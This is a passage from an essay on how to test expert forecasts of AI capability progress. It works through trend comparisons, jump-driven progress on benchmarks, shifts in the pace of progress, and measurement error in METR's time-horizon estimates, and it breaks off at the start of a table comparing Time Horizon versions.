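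Forecasts can be informative much further ahead when they cover events that have already been announced. Inflation forecasts for Japan were informative at least six quarters ahead when the sample included sales tax increases, which the government had announced well in advance.

How far ahead forecasts carry information also depends on how the outcome is defined. Breitung and Knüppel cite the economists Galbraith and Tkacz, who found that forecasts of quarter-to-quarter growth carry hardly any information beyond one quarter, while forecasts of growth over a full year carry it for about four quarters. Part of a full year's growth may already be known when the forecast is made. AI scores have the same problem because they include a baseline that is already known.

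Failing to find information at long horizons is weak evidence that forecasts carry none. Breitung and Knüppel simulated growth with a persistence like that of American GDP, so that current growth helps slightly to predict growth at any future date. With 100 forecasts, the regression estimated that forecasts were informative up to one quarter ahead in 66% of samples and up to two quarters ahead in 28%. It almost never detected the small amount of information at longer horizons. It would perform much worse on an AI panel with only a handful of resolved questions.

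The result also depends on who is forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Even if one panel has an information horizon of six months, other forecasters may have a longer one.

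### Content horizons and resolution

Galbraith and Tkacz called the distance beyond which forecasts are no more informative than the long-run mean the "content horizon". The Bank of Canada paper *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* estimates it for a range of economic variables and finds that many published studies give forecasts well beyond it. Meteorologists, by contrast, don't normally report forecasts past their content horizon. Breitung and Knüppel later developed a formal test of where the horizon lies.

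The same idea appears in a method that meteorologists use to split up forecast scores. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, extends it to all common types of forecast. For a forecast $F$ of a mean, scored by its squared error, it gives

$$E(Y-F)^2 = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y|F]\big)}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{E\big(F - E[Y|F]\big)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

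Here $E[Y|F]$ is the average outcome among all cases with the same forecast. Resolution measures how much these averages differ, so it is high if outcomes tend to be much higher when forecasts are higher. Miscalibration measures how far the forecasts are from those averages. The information horizon is how far ahead a forecast has to look for resolution to reach zero. Beyond it, correcting systematic mistakes can at best make the forecast as good as the long-run mean.

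Pohle found that the resolution of the Bank of England's inflation and growth forecasts gradually fell towards zero as they looked further ahead, after which miscalibration often rose. In the main American survey of professional forecasters, forecasts for the next quarter were much less accurate than those for the current quarter, and a loss of resolution explained the difference. These forecasters still clearly beat a statistical model that extrapolated from past values, so low resolution may reflect how hard the future is to predict rather than a lack of skill.

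### When scores trend upward

GDP growth fluctuates around an average, while the best score on a benchmark only rises. The average of past scores is a hopeless forecast for such a series, and almost anyone could beat it at any distance. Breitung and Knüppel's answer is to apply the tests to changes instead of levels, which again means using gains. For series like this, economists also often replace the mean with a "no change" forecast. The comparison then takes the form of a ratio that the economist Henri Theil proposed in 1958:

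$$U = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (Y-F)^2}{\sum (Y-N)^2}}$$

$N$ is the simple rule's forecast, and a value below 1 means that the experts did better than the rule. For AI there are two obvious rules, "no change" and "the trend continues", and they can give opposite verdicts. Here are invented three-year gains in points:

| Benchmark | Trend continues | Expert forecast | Realised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 12 |
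| B | 20 | 15 | 22 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 28 |
| D | 40 | 35 | 38 |

The experts' forecasts were much more accurate than a forecast of no change, with a $U$ of 0.20, and regressing realised gains on forecast gains gives a slope of 0.8. But they were less accurate than extrapolating the trend, with a $U$ of 2.7. The experts departed from the trend by five points on every benchmark, and these departures were unrelated to the outcomes.

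To test for information beyond the trend, put the trend's predicted gain $T_{ih}$ for benchmark $i$ at distance $h$ where Breitung and Knüppel have the mean. With $G_{ih}$ and $R_{ih}$ for the forecast and realised gains over the same distance, the regression is

$$R_{ih} - T_{ih} = a_h + \lambda_h\,(G_{ih} - T_{ih}) + e_{ih}$$

In the example, $\lambda_h$ is exactly zero. Setting every $T_{ih}$ to zero turns the rule into "no change" and brings back the slope of 0.8. Both results are correct, but the trend is usually the fairer comparison because anyone can extend a chart of past scores. The XPT's forecasts allow a similar comparison with simple rules.

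A trend extrapolation depends on which doubling time is chosen. The LEAP experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is close to the 3.6 hours that the long-run trend gives. But in April 2026, the month the survey opened, Kokotajlo and colleagues revised their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. If the 80% horizon doubles every four months from its baseline of 1.5 hours, it reaches 6.4 hours by the end of 2026.

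If we measure errors in doublings, the experts beat a forecast of "no change" if the outcome is above 2.3 hours. METR's result of 3.1 hours settled that comparison while the survey was still open. The experts beat the four-month trend only if the outcome is below 4.7 hours, and the dividing line for the older trend is 3.5 hours. A tester who chooses the comparison rule after seeing the outcome can therefore determine whether the experts win.

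The rule should also use only what people knew at the time. The direct comparison in the first version of Breitung and Knüppel's paper uses the average over the same years on which the forecasts are judged, which no forecaster could have known. The journal version (Breitung and Knüppel, 2021) adds tests against a running average of past data. Using a trend fitted in 2026 to judge forecasts made in 2025 would give the rule a similar unfair advantage.

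Finally, when experts are compared with a trend, every distance needs its own test. With a fixed mean, a tester can stop at the first distance where experts fail to beat it, because an efficient forecaster's errors grow with distance while the variance around the mean stays the same. But a trend's errors also grow with distance, perhaps faster than the experts' do. Experts might add nothing for the next six months, when nearly everything follows the trend, and still know which benchmarks will level off in three years. A tester following the usual procedure would stop at six months and report that the experts' forecasts carry no information.

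## When progress comes in jumps

In most of the examples so far, scores rise a little every month. In reality, the best score moves in steps, because it changes only when a company releases a stronger model and someone tests it. A forecast can therefore be right about the next five years and still look badly wrong after three months.

The date a model is tested matters as well as the date it is released. The RE-Bench score used to resolve the AI 2025 survey came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. The recorded high score can therefore lag behind the best model by months, or never include it.

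### One announcement on FrontierMath

The date of the baseline affects the realised gain as well as the forecast gain. OpenAI's o3 announcement in December 2024 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%, and by the end of 2025 the score was 40.7%. The gain over the year is therefore 38.7 points if the baseline is taken just before the announcement, but 16.7 if it is taken just after. The difference is proportionally larger on the logit scale (3.52 against 0.78), which gives more weight to the climb from 2% to 24%.

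Any test of the first few months also depends on whether those 22 points fall inside the window, and even a single jump can be hard to date. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) dates o3 to 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released it. A tester who counts only released models would place any gain from o3 in the second quarter of 2025, about four months after the announcement. Forecast questions therefore need to specify whether the announcement date or the release date counts.

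### A correct forecast under random jumps

The simplest model of such progress is a Poisson process. Jumps happen independently at a constant average rate, so the time since the last one is no guide to the next. With a rate of $\lambda$ jumps a year, the chance of exactly $n$ jumps in $t$ years is

$$P(N = n) = e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{(\lambda t)^n}{n!}$$

Suppose a benchmark jumps twice a year on average, at random times, and each jump adds five points. Experts who know this will correctly forecast an average gain of ten points a year. The chance of no progress in a window of $t$ years is $e^{-2t}$, which is 61% for three months.

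To see how widely the gain varies, divide the window into many tiny intervals, each with a small chance $p$ of a jump. The number of jumps in one interval has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, which is almost $p$. Adding up the intervals gives a mean and a variance of $\lambda t$ each. If every jump adds $J$ points, then

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the gain}}{\text{mean gain}} = \frac{J\sqrt{\lambda t}}{J\lambda t} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda t}}$$

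The size of the jumps cancels out, so only their expected number matters.

| Window | Expected jumps | Chance of no progress | Mean gain | Median gain | Spread relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 61% | 2.5 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 1 | 37% | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 2 | 14% | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 2 years | 4 | 2% | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 5 years | 10 | under 0.01% | 50 | 50 | 0.32 |

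The pace ratio, the gain divided by the expected 2.5 points, is nearly useless in the top row. It is 0 in 61% of windows, 2 in 30%, and 4 or more in the other 9%, so it is never close to 1 even though the forecast is exactly right.

Six months without progress gives an official only weak evidence about how often jumps occur. The chance of seeing no jump in that time is 37% if the rate is two a year and 61% if it is one. If both rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the slower one now has a probability of 62%. After two years without a jump, that probability would be 88%.

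The table also shows why medians for short windows mislead. Most three-month windows contain no jump, so the median gain is zero, while the occasional jump lifts the mean to 2.5 points. An expert asked for median gains should answer zero for each of the next four quarters and ten points for the year. Both answers are correct because medians need not add up across windows. Means always add up (here, four times 2.5 is ten), so anyone splitting a forecast into windows needs means.

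Real jumps differ in size, which widens the spread. If their standard deviation is as large as their average size, every figure in the last column rises by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. A regular release schedule narrows the spread. If equal jumps came exactly six months apart, every six-month window would contain one and the gain wouldn't vary. The Poisson figures are a reasonable starting point, but a tester who knows the companies' release habits could improve on them.

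### Jumps that many benchmarks share

The o3 model also raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 71.7%, but it raised the RE-Bench record only from 0.60 to 0.61. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks are correlated overall, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. A panel that forecasts 20 benchmarks may therefore be lucky or unlucky on most of them at once.

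Suppose that the forecast errors on $n$ benchmarks all have variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]$$

Independent errors would give $\sigma^2/n$. The number of independent benchmarks that would provide equally precise information is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 20 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent observations is 20/10.5, or 1.9. A test of whether AI as a whole is moving at the forecast pace therefore has about two observations. Adding benchmarks hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 here. A correlation of 0.5 isn't extreme. The Poisson model gives this value if half the jumps on each benchmark come from releases that lift all the benchmarks equally and the other half affect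 only that benchmark.

The window slope suffers much less, because the intercept absorbs whatever a release adds equally to every benchmark. If only the benchmarks' separate errors remain, the variance of the slope is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\sum_i (G_i - \bar G)^2}$$

so a higher correlation makes the slope more precise for a given size of error. The same 20 benchmarks can be nearly worthless for judging the average pace and quite informative about whether experts knew which scores would rise most.

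That holds only for the part of a jump that is equal across benchmarks. If a release adds 2, 6, 4 and 8 points to four benchmarks with forecast gains of 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, the average addition is 5 points, but the best-fitting line is $1 + 0.16\,G$. The release raises the intercept by only 1 point, adds 0.16 to the slope, and leaves residuals of up to 1.8 points. (If the tester first subtracts the average forecast gain from each $G_i$, the intercept rises by the full 5 points and the slope is unchanged.) For a two-year forecast, an even pace would give a slope of 0.25 over the first six months, and this release alone adds more than half of that.

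Slopes can therefore build up in jumps too. Suppose four such releases, all with the same effect, produce the whole full-period slope over 24 months, and each is equally likely to happen at any time. The chance that none falls in the first six months is $0.75^4$, or 32%, and the forecasts would then seem right only later on. The chance that at least two fall in those months is 26%, and at least half of the slope would then come from that period. The experts know the same amount in both cases. With so few shared releases, one panel's early or late pattern is weak evidence, however many benchmarks it covers. Stronger evidence requires forecasts made at other times.

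### When the pace itself changes

This section has so far assumed that the average rate of progress is constant, but it can change. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passage that The Indian Express quotes. The scores are from Anthropic's own capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model.

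A change like this can distort every test in a different way, regardless of what the experts knew. If a five-year forecast correctly extends the current pace, but progress speeds up to 1.9 times that pace after one year, total progress is 1 + 4 × 1.9 = 8.6 years' worth instead of five. The pace ratio is 1 in the first year and 1.72 over the whole period, which makes it look as if the experts knew only the near future. But if the speed-up multiplies the gains on all benchmarks, it also multiplies the later window slopes. The first year's share of the full-period slope then drops from 20% to 12%, which makes it look as if the experts knew more about the distant future.

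It is also hard to tell a faster pace from a single large jump. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Luisa Rodriguez describes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain reduces the speed-up to a factor of about 1.4. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview, likewise suggests that the gain may be temporary if computing power returns to its earlier trend.

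A jump alone doesn't explain the data, though. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that a step at Mythos alone could fit the public models, but says the unreleased models in METR's report rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refitted METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change comes ten weeks after the jump. Some acceleration at Anthropic therefore seems likely, but its size depends on how much of the rise one attributes to Mythos.

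METR had other evidence, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for the conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the other evidence, so outsiders can recheck little besides the scores.

Forecasts of the best score by any company depend on the pace of the whole frontier, not Anthropic's alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a reason in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. Because each company sped up once, the two doublings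 don't compound into a fourfold speedup of the frontier, and Anthropic may partly have been catching up. A tester who multiplied a panel's forecasts for the best score by 1.9 would probably overcorrect.

### Successive S-curves

A rival reading of earlier data implies a slowdown instead. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's time horizons fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a single S-curve to 15 leading models and found that growth in hours per year had peaked on 6 June 2025, the curve's inflection point. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that these errors aren't directly comparable. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally at any length, while the S-curve fit gives most weight to the longest horizons.

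They also propose a reason why progress might look exponential and then stop. Suppose capability is the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $x$ is time and $\alpha$ is the interval between inflection points. Well before its inflection point, each factor grows like $e^x$, so the product initially grows like $e^{kx}$. Once $j$ of the technologies have matured, only $k-j$ factors are still growing and the product grows roughly like $e^{(k-j)x}$. After the last one matures, the product levels off. In this model, steady exponential growth continues only if new technologies keep arriving. Ge and colleagues applied a two-factor version to METR's data and put the inflection point for basic language models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026.

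Later results have exceeded the ceiling implied by the single S-curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The longest 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, two months after the fitted inflection, so the ceiling could hardly have been much above four and a half hours. By May 2026, the Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Since 50% horizons are usually four to six times longer than 80% horizons, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of at least twelve hours.

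The version with two curves is harder to refute. It implies slower growth after the middle of 2026, and METR found no sign of that at Anthropic. But someone could add a third curve for AI that helps with AI research, and then a fourth. Each addition would fit the past without predicting anything. The idea becomes testable only if its supporters say in advance how many curves there are. Ge and colleagues didn't set out to make a rigorous forecast, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

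If new techniques do arrive in waves, though, fast periods tend to follow fast ones. Suppose the rate is either one or three jumps a year, with equal probability, and stays the same for the whole forecast. The average is still two a year, but the standard deviation divided by the mean is now 0.87 for a one-year forecast, 0.71 for two years and 0.59 for five, and it never drops below 0.5. A longer forecast averages out the random timing of individual jumps, but the uncertainty about whether the rate is fast or slow remains.

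### How soon a change of pace shows

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) simulated how quickly a doubling in the pace of progress could be detected. They generated artificial benchmark scores, estimated each model's ability from them, and fitted two straight lines with a break between them. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

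With false alarms that frequent, only 40% of the method's alarms would be correct if one period in five contained a real doubling, even if the method caught every one. On real data, it put a break in April 2024, after which the pace rose 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold chosen for an acceleration.

A slower check compares how well different curves predict later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability. On three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with a one-off jump between them and a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models. On the fourth, which limits models to five attempts at writing working code without outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so even a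 clear change of pace doesn't determine the future rate.

### What each remedy costs

Lengthening the window reduces the relative spread caused by jumps, but halving that spread takes four times as long. At two jumps a year, getting it down to a quarter of the mean takes eight years. A long window also can't show whether forecasts were informative about the first six months. Pooling the first six months after each of eight surveys still tests short-range forecasts and lowers the relative spread of the average pace to 0.35, but it takes four years if the six-month periods don't overlap.

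Another option is to count time in releases rather than six-month windows. The tester takes the next two models that set records and regresses their actual gains on the forecast gains. Every window then includes some progress, so this method suits the question of whether experts knew which benchmarks would improve most. But it ignores dates, which planners usually need, so a panel that expected four releases a year and got one could still pass.

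The tester also has to decide what counts as a release. In METR's data, dprkay noticed two pairs of models that looked like earlier and later versions of the same system, only 1.6 to 1.7 index points apart, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. Counting both versions would use up a window on almost no progress. Epoch AI draws a straight line between consecutive records and reads off a value for each day, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. This works for studying the past, but it can't settle a forecast on the day it comes due, because the line depends on a record that nobody has set yet.

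A waiting-time test uses the dates of jumps but not their sizes. If experts expect $\lambda$ jumps a year, the chance of waiting longer than $t$ years for the next one is $e^{-\lambda t}$. At two jumps a year, this falls to 5% after 18 months, so the tester can announce in advance that 18 months without a jump will count against the forecast. This rule is simple but weak, because if the true rate is only one jump a year, the wait exceeds 18 months just 22% of the time. Timing four jumps instead of one raises the chance of detecting the error to 46%, but extends the time limit to nearly four years. The tester must also define how large a rise counts as a jump, and a forecast that gets the sizes wrong can still pass.

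Asking experts for full distributions solves the problem of the zero median. In the Poisson example, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for three months are 0, 0 and 5 points, and a tester can't work out the mean of 2.5 from these. With probabilities for each possible gain (61% for none, 30% for five points, 9% for more), a tester can work out the mean and see that a quarter without progress was the most likely outcome. Giving these probabilities is more work for the panellists, who already answer several questions per survey. Testers also need many resolved questions to check whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and jumps that affect several questions at once reduce the number that count as independent.

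Fixing the windows in advance takes the least effort and prevents the worst abuse, which is choosing a window after seeing the results. Two years contain four six-month windows. Under the Poisson model, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them shows no progress and a 71% chance that at least one shows twice the forecast progress or more. Someone choosing afterwards could therefore usually present the same correct forecast as either far too high or far too low. Before comparing curves, Epoch AI chose six months as its main test distance. Ho and colleagues openly show the effect of a start date. They deliberately extrapolated from September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, and the trend slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

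A fixed window can still start the day after a jump like o3's, and the tester then has to accept the result. The tester can make the result depend less on any one day by announcing several start dates and averaging over them. But the windows overlap, so the average needs the same correction as repeated surveys. A large release also still affects every window that contains it.

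## When benchmarks measure with error

A benchmark record can also change when AI hasn't. A system tested twice on the same questions usually gets slightly different scores, testers revise their questions, and the top system on a leaderboard may rank first partly because of a lucky run. These errors can make a window regression look worse or better than it should, depending on which score they affect.

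### Where the error enters

In this example, the forecast period has two windows, and the first covers a quarter of the time. With exact scores, the slopes would be 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows the average slopes when one of the numbers contains random noise with a quarter of the variance of the true forecast gains.

| Noise in | First-window slope | Second-window slope | Full-period slope | First window's share |
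|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 25% |
| Final score | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 25% |
| Forecast | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 40% |

Random error in the final score carries over into the last realised gain. This error is unrelated to the forecasts, so the slope stays right on average but becomes less precise. If the error doubles the variance of the residuals, the tester needs twice as many benchmarks to get the same standard error.

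Forecasts contain noise because people round, rush or guess, and because a panel's median depends on who happened to answer. The noise spreads out the forecast gains without affecting the realised gains, so every slope shrinks by the same factor (here 1/1.25, or 0.8) and the shares don't change. The corrected slope of 1 is the right one for describing what the experts know, but a planner who only has their noisy answers should use the uncorrected slope and expect 0.8 points of progress for each extra point forecast.

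### Why a baseline error counts twice

Noise in the baseline is more troublesome because it makes forecasts look more short-range than they are. Write $y_0 = y_0^* + u$ for the measured baseline, where $y_0^*$ is the true value and $u$ the error. The experts forecast a score $F$ that doesn't depend on $u$. With stars for the true gains, the measured ones are

$$G = F - y_0 = G^* - u, \qquad R_1 = y_1 - y_0 = R_1^* - u$$

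If a lucky run puts the baseline three points too high, the forecast gain and the realised gain in the first window are both three points too small. Across many benchmarks, this shared error produces a positive correlation between the two gains even if the experts know nothing about future progress.

To find its size, let $k = \operatorname{Var}(u)/\operatorname{Var}(G^*)$ and assume that the errors are unrelated to the true gains. The estimated slope for the first window is then

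$$\hat b_1 = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R_1, G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)} = \frac{b_1\operatorname{Var}(G^*) + \operatorname{Var}(u)}{\operatorname{Var}(G^*) + \operatorname{Var}(u)} = \frac{b_1 + k}{1 + k}$$

The realised gain in the second window is $y_2 - y_1$, which doesn't involve the baseline, so its slope only shrinks:

$$\hat b_2 = \frac{b_2}{1+k}$$

With $b_1 = 0.25$, $b_2 = 0.75$ and $k = 0.25$, the estimates are 0.50/1.25 = 0.40 and 0.75/1.25 = 0.60. They still add up to 1, so the error doesn't show up in the full-period slope.

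Measurement error helps useless forecasts even more. If both true slopes are zero, the first-window estimate is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, close to the 0.25 that perfect forecasts would produce if progress kept an even pace. The second-window estimate is zero, so the results look like those of experts who can forecast only the near future.

Small benchmarks can be this noisy. If a system would solve half of a large pool of questions, its score has a standard error of 7.1 points on a random 50 of them and 2.9 points on 300. If the true forecast gains have a standard deviation of 15 points, $k$ is about 0.22 and the first-window slope is 0.39 with 50 questions. With 300 questions, $k$ is about 0.04 and the slope is 0.28.

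That calculation includes luck in the choice of questions, but this luck persists if a tester reuses the same questions. An error that persists in every later score cancels out of the realised gains and remains only in the forecast gain, where it acts like noise in the forecast and shrinks all the slopes equally. Only error that disappears by the next measurement, such as luck in a single run, makes forecasts look more short-range.

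The bias also disappears if experts forecast a gain on top of the measured baseline. Then $F = y_0 + G^*$, so $G = G^*$, and the error remains only in the realised gain, where it adds noise. LEAP's organisers give panellists the best score so far but ask for a future score, and probably only some of them start from the given figure. If forecasts shift by half of any baseline error, the estimates are 0.35 and 0.71. A survey could avoid most of the problem by asking how many points the score will rise above the stated baseline.

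### Records and ceilings

The baseline is usually the highest of several noisy scores, so it tends to be too high. If $n$ equally good systems take a test with normally distributed noise, the highest score exceeds their true ability by an average of 0.56 standard deviations for two systems, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. If the noise has a standard deviation of three points, going from two systems to ten raises the expected record by 2.9 points even if the systems are no better.

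If the record exceeds the true score by the same amount on every benchmark, the intercept absorbs the excess. But testers run far more systems on popular benchmarks, so the excess will be larger there. Those benchmarks then have smaller forecast gains and often smaller first gains as well. This is the same baseline bias as before. Running each record-setting system a second time and using only the new score removes the selection effect, because the new score wasn't chosen for being high.

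Scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise. Suppose four benchmarks have baselines of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Experts expect AI to close nine tenths of the gap to 100% on each, and in the first window it closes a fifth. The forecast gains are 72, 54, 36 and 18 points, and the realised gains are 16, 12, 8 and 4. The two sets of gains fit perfectly, with a slope of 0.22, but the experts only had to know that scores stop at 100% to produce that fit. Dividing each gain by the available room gives the same forecast for all four benchmarks, so there is no variation in the forecasts to test.

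Ho and colleagues point out that some benchmarks contain many errors, which lower the highest achievable score. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system scores about 95%. The logit scale should then use the distance to the real ceiling $c$, as in $\ln\frac{p}{c-p}$. A rise from 90% to 93% is 0.39 logits on the ordinary scale but 0.95 with a ceiling of 95%, so a tester who ignores the wrong answers would underestimate late progress by more than half. However, the result is very sensitive to the assumed ceiling.

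### How uncertain a time horizon is

METR's time-horizon estimates become less reliable when AI can do most of the available tasks. METR runs each system about eight times on each of some 230 tasks, which belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate the fitted curve. With $h$ for the 50% horizon and $\beta$ for the steepness of the curve, the horizon at any other success rate $p$ is

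$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

To calculate the confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks within them and attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Most of its width is above the estimate because the system solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its ability ended.

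The interval describes how the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. Two systems tested on the same tasks share much of the error that comes from the choice of tasks, so the ratio of their horizons should be more certain than either horizon alone.

In March 2026 METR examined how much the estimates also depend on its own modelling choices. The mistake it corrected that month was a penalty on steep curves. The penalty had made the curves too shallow, which lengthened recent systems' 50% horizons. The correction shortened those horizons by up to 20%.

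The shape of the curve can also give a better system a shorter 50% horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes only, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although this hypothetical system was strictly better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Across a range of reasonable curves, the system's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, and its 80% horizon, which is the one LEAP's panellists forecast, varied by a factor of 2.

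A few tasks can substantially change a model's measured time horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench tasks, on which the model did exceptionally well. METR found no sign of cheating and suspects that the difference reflects noise in the measure.

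### Errors in the human times

Task lengths are estimates. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of people who completed a task, or a researcher's estimate if nobody did. It found that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest therefore probably include many whose length is overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems.

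METR used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", to estimate the size of this effect. Since it couldn't remove the noise, it added more, refitted the horizons on 200 artificial datasets at each noise level, and extended the trend backwards. With $\lambda$ for the amount of added noise as a multiple of the existing amount, it fitted

$$h(\lambda) = h_{\text{observed}}\,e^{\gamma\lambda}$$

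and set $\lambda = -1$ to estimate the horizon without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. A version that gives all systems the same slope had started from a lower estimate and ended at 7 hours 51 minutes, so the correction brought the two into near agreement. But adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon, and METR couldn't rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0% and 60%.

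The correction matters for short windows because it mostly affects the newest systems. By Lee's figures, the longest horizon rose from 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 six months later, doubling every three months. METR found that task-length noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so only the later figure needs correcting. Reducing it to 7 hours 38 minutes lengthens the doubling time to 4.5 months. A tester comparing forecasts with progress over those six months could therefore reach quite different conclusions from the same test runs, depending on which figure they used.

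Estimates of long-run growth look much more secure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the results, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, whereas the SIMEX correction lowers them. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

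An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect doubling times, because it cancels out of the ratio between horizons. But it can make a forecast in hours hard to interpret. If the factor of 2.3 also applies to 80% horizons, the LEAP experts' 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 could correspond to a true horizon from 1.5 to 7.8 hours, which is roughly the range from their baseline to their forecast for 2030. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time as well as the horizons. Testing this requires data that METR hasn't published.

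Even an exact doubling need not mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the straight line in METR's model with a flexible curve $f$ shared by all systems:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the system's ability. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's, and it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the trend from the years when AI was crossing the flat part may have been extrapolating from unusually easy progress.

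### The November 2026 update

METR knew it was running out of hard tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. In early 2026, a METR employee guessed in the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that horizons on such tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that colleagues could build tasks long enough to measure such horizons.

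The chart based on the existing tasks ended in May with Claude Mythos. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities needed for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Their update included work that requires judgement, as well as the longer tasks mentioned earlier. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

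Longer tasks should help to find the upper limit of a system's ability, but it is hard to measure how long they take people. In the previous version of its task set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Scores on judgement tasks depend partly on the markers' opinions. A forecast of the 80% horizon made in April 2026 was based on the old tasks, so testing it on the new ones requires a way to link results from the two versions.

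### When the test changes

METR has changed versions before. In January 2026, it replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR retested 14 systems, with these results for four of them:

| System | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
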